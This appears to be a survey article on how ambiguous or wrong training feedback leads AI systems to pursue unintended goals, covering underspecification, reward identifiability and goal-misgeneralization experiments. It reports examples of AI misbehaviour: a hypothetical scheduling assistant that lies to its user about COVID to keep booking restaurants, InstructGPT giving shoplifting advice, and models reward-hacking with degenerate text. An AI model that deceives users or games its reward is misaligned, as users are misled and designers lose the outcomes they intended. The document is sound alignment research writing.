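# Underdetermined objectives as a source of goal misgeneralization and reward misspecification

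## Wrong feedback and ambiguous feedback

An objective is underdetermined when the evidence a system learns from fits more than one goal. This is common in machine learning because designers seldom write out what a system should do in every circumstance. They supply examples, scores or ratings, and a training procedure adjusts the system until it performs well on them. If two goals require the same behaviour throughout training, designers cannot tell from good training results which one the system has acquired. This matters to researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, because the two goals may require different behaviour once the system is in use.

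Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives numbers in return, and training adjusts the system to increase their total. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its actions in each situation, and training changes this rule. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the system encounters in training and how often each occurs. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those situations and the ones it encounters later. Situations outside the training range are *off-distribution*.

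Feedback is wrong when it rewards behaviour the designers do not want, a problem called *misspecification*. It is ambiguous when it is right as far as it goes but fits more than one goal or policy, which is called *underspecification*. The two problems need different repairs. Designers have to correct wrong feedback, and collecting more of it only entrenches the fault. Ambiguous feedback has no errors to correct, so designers need to add situations in which the candidate goals would call for different behaviour.

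### A scheduling assistant under two rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic Alice prefers video calls, but the assistant keeps booking tables. When she asks for a call in the paper's invented dialogue, the assistant reminds her of the curry she has been missing and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID. The paper does not specify how the designers rewarded the assistant, which determines whether the failure is reward misspecification or goal misgeneralization.

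Suppose the designers gave the assistant one point per booking. The feedback was then wrong from the start, because a dinner Alice did not want, or a second table on the same evening, earned a point in training like any other booking. An assistant that talks her into unneeded dinners is doing what earns points, and this can happen without a pandemic. Anyone who had compared the points with Alice's wishes could have found the fault in the training records.

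Suppose instead that Alice rated every arrangement accurately and gave all her ratings while she still liked restaurants. Two candidate goals can be written as reward functions. "Book restaurants" gives 1 to a restaurant dinner and 0 to anything else. "Book what Alice prefers" gives 1 to whatever suits her at the time and 0 to anything else. Before the pandemic, the two functions assign the same number to every arrangement, so more ratings from those months would not distinguish them. During the pandemic, they assign different numbers to every restaurant dinner and every video call. "Book what Alice prefers" is the *intended goal*, and "book restaurants" is a *proxy goal*, which calls for the same or nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not everywhere.

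The ratings fit both goals equally well, so which one the assistant learns depends on the learning method's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it settle on one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. It also depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers with which a neural network starts. If the assistant settles on restaurants and pursues them skilfully through the pandemic, the result is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent outside its training distribution but pursues a goal other than the intended one, although its training feedback was correct. The absence of a pandemic is one of many conditions that hold constant through training. Shah and colleagues also list the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries. A learned goal could depend on any of these conditions without anyone noticing.

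Shah and colleagues use three objectives from Ortega and colleagues to locate the fault in each version. The *ideal* objective is what the designers have in mind, the *design* objective is what they use to build the system, and the *revealed* objective is the one that best describes what the system does.

| | One point per booking | Alice's accurate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Arrange what Alice prefers | Arrange what Alice prefers |
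| Design objective | Number of bookings | Her ratings, all from before the pandemic |
| Revealed objective | Make as many bookings as possible | Book restaurants |
| Where the gap lies | Between ideal and design | Between design and revealed |
| Usual name | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |

Other writers distinguish the two less clearly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that goal misspecification often results from under-specification, which merges the two categories that the table separates, and adds that one system can have both failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one with a model that draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. This is close to the usage here but omits the condition that the feedback was correct.

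*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gives a test that doesn't rely on the distinction between inner and outer alignment. The test is to score the bad behaviour with the reward function used in training. A system that exploits a wrong reward scores high, while a misgeneralizing system scores low because it is pursuing something else. The assistant that gets one point per booking scores high when it books unnecessary dinners. The assistant that learned from ratings scores low when it books a restaurant during the pandemic, because Alice rates the booking poorly.

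The test may not give the expected result here, because the dialogue ends with Alice giving in. If she believes the falsehood about vaccines and enjoys her curry, she may rate the evening highly. The test would then point to wrong feedback, even though training included no rating of that sort. So the test works only where the reward can still be trusted in the new situation, and distribution shift makes that uncertain.

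### Underspecification in ordinary machine learning

Ambiguous feedback was a problem before people worried about goals, and it also affects systems that only classify or predict. The standard reference is D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Their simplest illustration is a textbook epidemic model whose two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A β of 0.5 with four infectious days and a β of 0.35 with ten both give growth of 0.25 per day, but the model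 predicts that about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 36% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure. Dermatologists sometimes draw in ink around a suspicious mole, and a classifier trained on such photographs may come to rely on the ink. The most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use this misleading cue, because the ink carries information that the rest of the image lacks. In an underspecified problem, a sound predictor is among the most accurate ones, but the pipeline has no way to favor it over the others.

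In one case study, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines every random choice in training. On ordinary test photographs, their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Changes in brightness had much less effect, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Accuracy on clean photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do well on degraded ones. A larger network, with far more pre-training and 86.2% accuracy on clean photographs, showed the same pattern. Across 30 copies, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points on clean photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered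 contrast.

Later work made the idea more precise and applied it to newer systems. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define the degree of underspecification as the size of the largest set of models that fit the training and validation data well but give different predictions off-distribution, relative to the set of all models a method could return. Accuracy on the training distribution therefore cannot, without further assumptions, identify the model that will perform well on other distributions. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

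The effect persists in modern models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports that, across six seeds, speech recognizers built on language models had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings of the kind used in training, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. With a decoder four times the size, and only three seeds, the gaps were 0.06 and 2.66 points. There is also some evidence that scale helps. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the next-word predictions of differently seeded language models differed over the course of training. Only the larger models' predictions converged again, late in training.

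These results apply to goals only with two cautions. First, a network that misreads a pixelated photograph is performing badly, not skilfully pursuing something else. The seed experiments therefore show that data can leave a policy undetermined, but not that the policy will be competent and misdirected. Second, varying the seed reveals ambiguity only where chance determines which solution the network learns. If the inductive bias is strong, every copy may learn the same unintended solution. The game-playing agents of Langosco and colleagues, for example, pursued their unintended goals consistently across seeds. Convergence among large language models is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because models can converge on a proxy as well as on the intended goal.

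### Two hard cases

In the cases so far it was clear what the feedback was, but with real systems it often is not. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it recommended quiet corners of the shop, small items and switched bar codes. Shah and colleagues offer this as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback just as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful".

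Shah and colleagues also give the rival explanation. OpenAI's team had told its labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. Labellers who followed that instruction might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback was wrong. One of InstructGPT's creators privately guessed that the truth was in between, and that rewards on such questions were noisy because some labellers favoured the harmful answer and others didn't. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, which seems right because the advice reads the same under all three explanations. Scoring it with the training reward doesn't help, since that depends on what the labellers would have preferred, which is the point in dispute, so only the training records could settle the question.

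Even the records might not show whether a failure came from wrong or ambiguous feedback. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes sorting failures by whether they stem primarily from incorrect training rewards or from inductive biases. If labellers favoured the harmful answer four times in ten, both causes contributed, and the definition doesn't specify when one counts as primary. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) concede in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that wrong training inputs and flawed generalization may not be clearly separable. For example, in one of their scenarios a coding system earns reward whenever the developers deploy its changes, including changes with subtle defects. They list this as incorrect feedback, but they also describe "write good code" and "get changes deployed" as two goals that fit the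 training information. Both descriptions can hold only if defective changes were deployed so rarely that the good-code goal still fitted nearly all the data.

A different problem arises when the designers write the reward function themselves and it works perfectly in every situation they considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her reward function covers grass and dirt, the terrain she expects, but the robot then encounters lava. In the simplest version of the problem, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of the terrain it crosses. The training maps contain no lava, so the weight on lava always multiplies zero, and a harsh penalty, no penalty and a bonus all produce the same routes in training. Her function happens to include no penalty for lava, so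 the robot drives straight into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reward misspecified. It is also misspecified under the scoring test, since the route across the lava scores well on the function as the designer wrote it. But everything she checked was right, and several reward functions fitted it equally well, so the case also meets the definition of underspecification. Langosco and colleagues insist that misgeneralization can occur under a perfectly specified reward, but they grant that a designer's proxy of this kind produces similar failures.

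The disagreement is about whether a specification can be called correct in situations where nobody has checked it. In the formal framework of Shah and colleagues, the score depends on the training data, so "correct" can only mean correct on those data, and the engineer's reward meets that standard. If the specification is instead a rule for all possible situations, hers was wrong from the start, and hardly any reward function for a complicated world would be correct.

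How a system uses the reward function after training is a better guide to classifying its failure than either definition. The engineer's robot uses the function to plan each new route, so the missing penalty directly causes the accident, and "wrong reward" is a fair description. Other systems learn a policy and no longer use any reward. The value the function would assign to lava never affected that policy, so the failure must be explained by the feedback the system received and its inductive bias. Alice's assistant and InstructGPT are both systems of this second kind.

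As a remedy, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the narrower reading of "correct" into the robot. The robot assumes the engineer chose the written reward because it led to good behaviour on the training maps, and treats it as evidence about what she wants. Formally, the probability that she would write a given function rises exponentially with how well the resulting behaviour serves her true reward on those maps. The written reward provides no evidence about the lava weight, so the robot keeps whatever range of weights it considered possible beforehand. It then picks the route that does best under the worst of a sample of candidate rewards. In simulations with 5% lava on the test maps, these robots reliably stayed off the lava when they could sense each terrain type directly. They did less well when they relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar types, which sometimes mistook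 lava for the target. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, among its candidates. Another limitation is that the robot avoids unfamiliar terrain even when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold too, and they expected that it would do better to go back and ask the designer.

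## How much data can reveal about a reward function

The engineer in the lava example wrote her reward function by hand. When a task is too complicated for that, designers can have a system learn the reward function from people. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner observes a demonstrator's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. In learning from comparisons, people choose the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the learner looks for a reward function that gives their choice the higher total reward. Developers of language models often fit a reward function to people's choices between answers and then train the language model to score well on it.

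Both methods infer a reward function from its effects, but several reward functions can have the same effects. If two reward functions would lead a demonstrator to act identically, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. This problem is called *partial identifiability*, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind can only narrow the reward function to a set of candidates. How much this matters depends on how the candidates differ and what the designers want to use the reward function for.

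### Ambiguity that a new environment would expose

Some candidate reward functions differ in ways that don't affect behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this ambiguity *representational*. For example, an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first list into the second. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward function in this category, since it makes every policy equally good and therefore fits any behaviour.

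*Experimental* ambiguity is more serious. It arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in another. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. This policy is consistent with a reward at x alone, but also with an additional, smaller reward at square y, which the agent passes through whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. The experimenter could then move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent goes to y, then y must be rewarding, and the distances indicate how its reward compares with that of x.

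Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely rearrange the environment can make experimental ambiguity as small as desired. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. The experimenter then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best state and a 70% chance of the worst, that state has a reward of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

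Real experimenters have less freedom. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the experimenter could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square had a reward of 10 and five others had a reward of 1. With a single maze, even the best of many variants of a standard method had an error of more than 5. Choosing further mazes to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible was an effective way to recover the rewards. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) later took a similar approach, using several tasks and aiming to generalize to new ones.

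### When the ambiguity is harmless

Designers do not always need to know which candidate is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a condition for when they can ignore the question. Let f be the function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate in unlimited quantity, such as a demonstrator's policy. Let g be the function that takes a reward function and returns whatever the designers want to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions R₁ and R₂,

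f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

A learner may settle on any reward function that fits the data. The condition guarantees that the designers will compute the same result from any of these functions as from the true one.

The best-known harmless change is *potential shaping*. It assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s, with zero for states where the task ends. If R₁(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, the new reward is

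R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount rate, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent collects each state's potential on arrival and pays it back on leaving, so the changes cancel along any route, except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting state.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot can finish a job through either of two rooms. Room A gives a reward of 0 on entry and 10 on completion, and room B gives 4 and then 5. Route A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and route B is worth 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5. Now suppose room A has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. Entering A now gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and finishing from A gives 10 − 10 = 0. Route A is still worth 9, and the robot still prefers it. The two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, even though on route A the first rewards finishing the job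 and the second rewards entering the room.

Another change, which I'll call redistribution, matters when an action can lead to several states.

It alters the rewards of individual outcomes but keeps each action's average reward the same. With these two changes, we can state what Skalse and colleagues proved about the common sources of data.

| Data, in unlimited quantity | What remains open |
|---|---|
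| An optimal demonstrator's policy | Any reward function with the same best actions in every state |
| A noisily rational demonstrator's policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of behaviour of any length | Rewards for steps that cannot occur in the environment |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
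| Noiseless comparisons of pieces of any length | Rewards for impossible steps and the scale of the rest; in some environments, everything but the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

A noisily rational demonstrator usually picks the better action and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The entry for optimal demonstrators assumes that when several actions are tied for best, they take each of them at least some of the time, and that the learner knows what they would do in every state. A learner that sees only their actual runs has very little information about states they never visit.

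Noise in people's choices makes comparisons more informative about reward. In the standard model, the odds that people prefer one piece of behaviour to another depend on the difference in total reward between the two. If they prefer a certain step to no step 88% of the time, the step has a reward of about 2 on the model's scale. Without noise, they would prefer it every time, whether its reward was 2 or 200. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

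Reassuringly, they show that most of these sources are enough to compute an optimal policy as long as the environment stays fixed. Noiseless comparisons are the exception. Suppose an agent can decline a gamble and get 0, or accept it and have an equal chance of reaching x, worth 10, or y, worth −8. Accepting is worth 1 on average, so the best policy accepts. Noiseless comparisons establish only that x is better than declining and declining is better than y. Rewards of 1 for x and −2 for y fit those comparisons, but they make the gamble worth −0.5, so an agent that optimized them would decline.

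### When the environment changes

A noisily rational demonstrator's choices depend on the gamble's average value, which is 1. The choices therefore fit a learned reward of 1 for x and 1 for y just as well as the true rewards of 10 and −8. This error does no harm until the odds change, because both reward functions favour accepting the gamble at the original odds.

Now suppose y becomes 90% likely. The true average reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.2, but the average learned reward is still 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. An agent that optimizes the learned reward keeps accepting, even though declining would give a reward of 0. Its *regret*, the amount by which its expected return falls short of the best achievable, is 6.2 per gamble.

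Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be of any size. Take any true reward function and any two environments in which some actions have different chances of leading to each state. For those actions, choose any average rewards at all. Some reward function fits the original data as well as the true one does and produces exactly the chosen averages in the new environment. In the gamble, the learned rewards r(x) and r(y) must satisfy two equations:

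0.5 r(x) + 0.5 r(y) = 1, to fit the demonstrations, and

0.1 r(x) + 0.9 r(y) = L, to give the chosen average L after the change.

Because the probabilities differ, the equations have a solution for every L. For an average of 100, the rewards are −122.75 for x and 124.75 for y.

The theorem shows that the data do not guarantee that a learner will avoid such a reward function. Whether it chooses one depends on its inductive bias. A preference for small numbers would exclude −122.75 and 124.75, but it would favour 1 and 1 over the true values.

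Ambiguous feedback can thus turn into a wrong reward. The demonstrator's choices were accurate, but they left the reward learner with an underspecified problem. The next stage of training receives only the learned reward function, which is wrong for the new odds. An agent that accepts the gamble scores well on that function, so the scoring test of Langosco and colleagues would classify the failure as misspecification. Further training on the learned reward would only make the agent accept the gamble more reliably.

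The theorem covers every kind of demonstration in the table, but not noisy comparisons of short pieces of behaviour, because these let people judge x against y directly. Even those comparisons provide no information about steps that were impossible in training, such as driving onto lava when the training environment had none. Data from more than one environment would also help. If the learner had watched the demonstrator under both sets of odds, the two averages would have determined both rewards.

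The result also depends on rewards that vary with the successor state, the state an action leads to. If rewards depend only on the current state and the action, redistribution is impossible, and the long-run values of the actions determine the reward function uniquely. Modellers can usually put a problem in this form by adding states, but Skalse and colleagues point out that the learner may have no data about the added states. In the gamble, x and y could become states with their own rewards, but if the demonstrator had nothing to decide after reaching them, its behavior would still reveal only the average.

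### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

So far the learner has known how the demonstrator's choices depend on her reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of this dependence, called a *behavioural model*, will be completely right, because a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, although better models reduced the errors. The learner could instead infer the behavioural model and the reward function together from the same data, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this approach always admits degenerate solutions if the learner favours simple explanations.

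Even a correct behavioural model may not be enough to determine the reward function. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers how people weigh future rewards. Standard models multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ. *Hyperbolic discounting*, which fits human behaviour better, multiplies it by 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k and allows preferences to reverse over time. In the paper's example, k is 1, and joining a gym, exercising and enjoying the benefits give rewards of −1, −16 and 30 in successive steps. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the new member may go home instead.

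Suppose the demonstrators use non-standard discounting, and the learner models this correctly and has unlimited data. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where tasks end within a fixed number of steps, the data are still too ambiguous to determine which policies are optimal under standard discounting. For any true reward function, another one produces the same demonstrator behaviour but has different optimal policies under standard discounting. The proof requires only that the two kinds of discounting give different weight to the next step. The result for fixed environments therefore does not extend to demonstrators who discount differently from the system that will use the reward.

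Comparisons have a similar problem. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) note that the usual model gives each answer a single score. But people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent those preferences. They also describe an automated judge that is biased towards long answers. Collecting more of its judgements gives a more precise estimate of the biased score, which still differs from what users want.

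### Inferring what a trained system will do

People may also try to infer the objective of a trained AI system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about such a system's choices in a new environment. They begin by assuming, generously, that the system maximizes a utility the observer can measure, that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment, and that the observer knows those effects too. But the observer does not know the system's *world model*, the set of causal relationships it uses to predict what would happen in other environments.

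In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose success depends partly on blood pressure. Some patients then start taking another drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the original patients had. Two world models match the original data exactly. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients on the new drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. An observer cannot tell which model the system uses, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

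Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after a known change of this kind. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were common in the original environment. If the observer and the system know that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

Prediction is even harder if the system has learned a proxy for the intended utility. Bellot and colleagues calculate the smallest advantage that the medical AI might assign to treatment 1 over treatment 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer can rule out treatment 0 only if this number is above zero. It is −0.4 when the observer knows the utility. It falls to −0.64 if the AI has a proxy that registers success in at least 90% of the cases where treatment succeeds, and to −1, which gives the observer no information, if the relation between proxy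 and utility is unknown. Observing the system in more environments narrows the range. The theorems cover only predictions from behaviour, so studying a system's internal workings might still allow better ones.

An auditor can at least estimate how much ambiguity remains. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a probability distribution over a language model's possible reward functions instead of a single best guess. So that they could check their results against a known reward, they trained models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then paired each trained model's continuations with those of the original model and inferred which rewards would explain a preference for the trained model's text. They did this in five rounds, using each round's distribution as the starting point for the next.

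With Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, the five-round procedure identified the trained model's text in 75.2% of pairs, and a single-round fit did so in 76.0%. The five-round procedure left much less ambiguity, though an auditor could not have seen this from accuracy alone. The log-determinant of the covariance, which measures the distribution's volume on a logarithmic scale, was −196 for the single-round fit and −897 after five rounds.

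Bou and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train the original model. When trained on the first round's reward, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is *reward hacking*, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier did, and the text remained fluent. But the rewards also became more accurate over the rounds, so a poorer fit may explain part of the first-round failure.

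The distribution can also help identify text on which the inferred reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant marker words into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a toxicity score reached only 0.55 to 0.58, while the variance of the inferred reward reached 0.86 to 0.88. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the method uses a linear reward, whose variance grows as a text's features move away from the average.

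The true reward may lie outside even a narrow distribution. The method considers only weighted sums of fixed text features, which Bou and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive for complex behaviour. They tested it on models with at most 8 billion parameters and used classifiers in place of human judges. They also treated each response as a single step, so the audit does not cover the longer sequences of actions and consequences that the transfer theorem applies to.

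## Goal misgeneralization: definitions and experiments

Identifiability theory can show which goals fit a set of data, but not which of them a trained system will pursue. Researchers have to find that out by training systems and observing them in new situations. They also need a criterion for whether a system is pursuing a goal at all, because a system that does badly there may have just stopped working.

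### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning by comparing two explanations of what a system does, an approach taken from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). One explanation describes the system as a *device*, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and the other describes it as an *agent*, which optimizes a goal. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

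Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions that a policy produces. Its probability under each explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R, and

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over device rules d.

Here η is a *prior*, the weight an observer gives each candidate before seeing any behaviour. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in an off-distribution test environment and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there.

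The prior over goals can decide whether an observer should explain a system's behavior by treating it as an agent. Suppose a system makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, along the only shortest path to a corner. Suppose also that an agent always takes the shortest path to its goal, and that the observer considers 100 goals equally likely. The path then has a probability of about 1/100 if the system is an agent. If the system is a device that moves in a random direction each time, with all four equally likely, the probability is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The agent explanation therefore fits the path much better, but it would fit worse than the device explanation if there were ten billion equally likely goals.

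Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They tested the definition on scripted movements in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. For their game-playing systems, they watched the behaviour and then proposed a plausible proxy goal.

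Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. It occurs when, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one. A system is *capable* of a task if people can tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could train it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent* with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning.

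The capability condition changes how some failures are classified. For example, a delivery robot might be trained by taking parcels to a woman who always sits at the same desk. She then moves upstairs, and the robot, which has never learned to climb stairs, takes her parcel to the old desk. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the robot earns little reward and heads efficiently for the wrong place. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a failure of capability, because the robot could not have reached her.

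Shah and colleagues don't specify how quick "quickly" has to be, and they call their account of capability provisional. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares a system's performance with what it could achieve by using its capabilities fully. A weak system can then count as fully goal-directed on a task it does imperfectly. But researchers first have to define and measure the relevant capabilities separately.

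"Another goal" is loosely defined too, since any behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Shah and colleagues therefore chose examples in which the system did nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such choice is objective. A mouse's path through a maze may fit the goal of reaching a particular piece of cheese, finding any cheese, or ending its hunger. This objection matters less when researchers can set up a situation in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour, because they can then test which goal fits.

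Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally. Orseau and colleagues note that it is natural to say "it wants to win" even of a purely reactive network that plays Go. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a test based only on what a system does can wrongly count something as an agent, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They reserve the word "agent" for systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A trained policy that has stopped learning generally fails this test, but the training process that produced it can pass. The experiments below show that a goal can describe a policy's behaviour well, which is a weaker claim than saying the policy represents that goal internally.

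### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels so that agents cannot succeed by memorizing a few. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

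An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it by chance. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by treating the coin as invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, which might mean that it attracted them slightly. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a crude policy of always moving or jumping right got it in 55.50%. They attribute the gap to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, so an agent can reach a 59% success rate almost entirely by chance.

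Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere.

The CoinRun agent also contained two different proxies. Its training method uses an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's proxy is therefore best described as "reach the wall", while the actor's is "move right". This suggests that the actor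 might learn a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right values.

In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way). This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, because nothing in training favoured "line" over "yellow object".

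Later work complicates the view that the agent simply chose colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that shrinking the images for the agent had made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

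Their explanation is that the images store yellow as red plus green, and an agent can learn to detect the yellow line through either channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line, so its choice of the gem is weak evidence that it prefers the gem's shape. Agents that differed only in their random seed came to rely on different channels and had different preferences. The explanation is incomplete, because an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line.

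### An agent that follows bad advice

The clearest example of goal misgeneralization that was not designed as a demonstration comes from research on agents that learn by watching others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route, although following earned no reward in itself.

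Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing reward, even though it received its past rewards as input. It did far worse than a random policy, which would usually finish with a reward of 0 or 1. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent merely got stuck. This contrast is the main reason to separate goal misgeneralization from other failures, because a system that keeps its skills can do more damage than one that breaks down.

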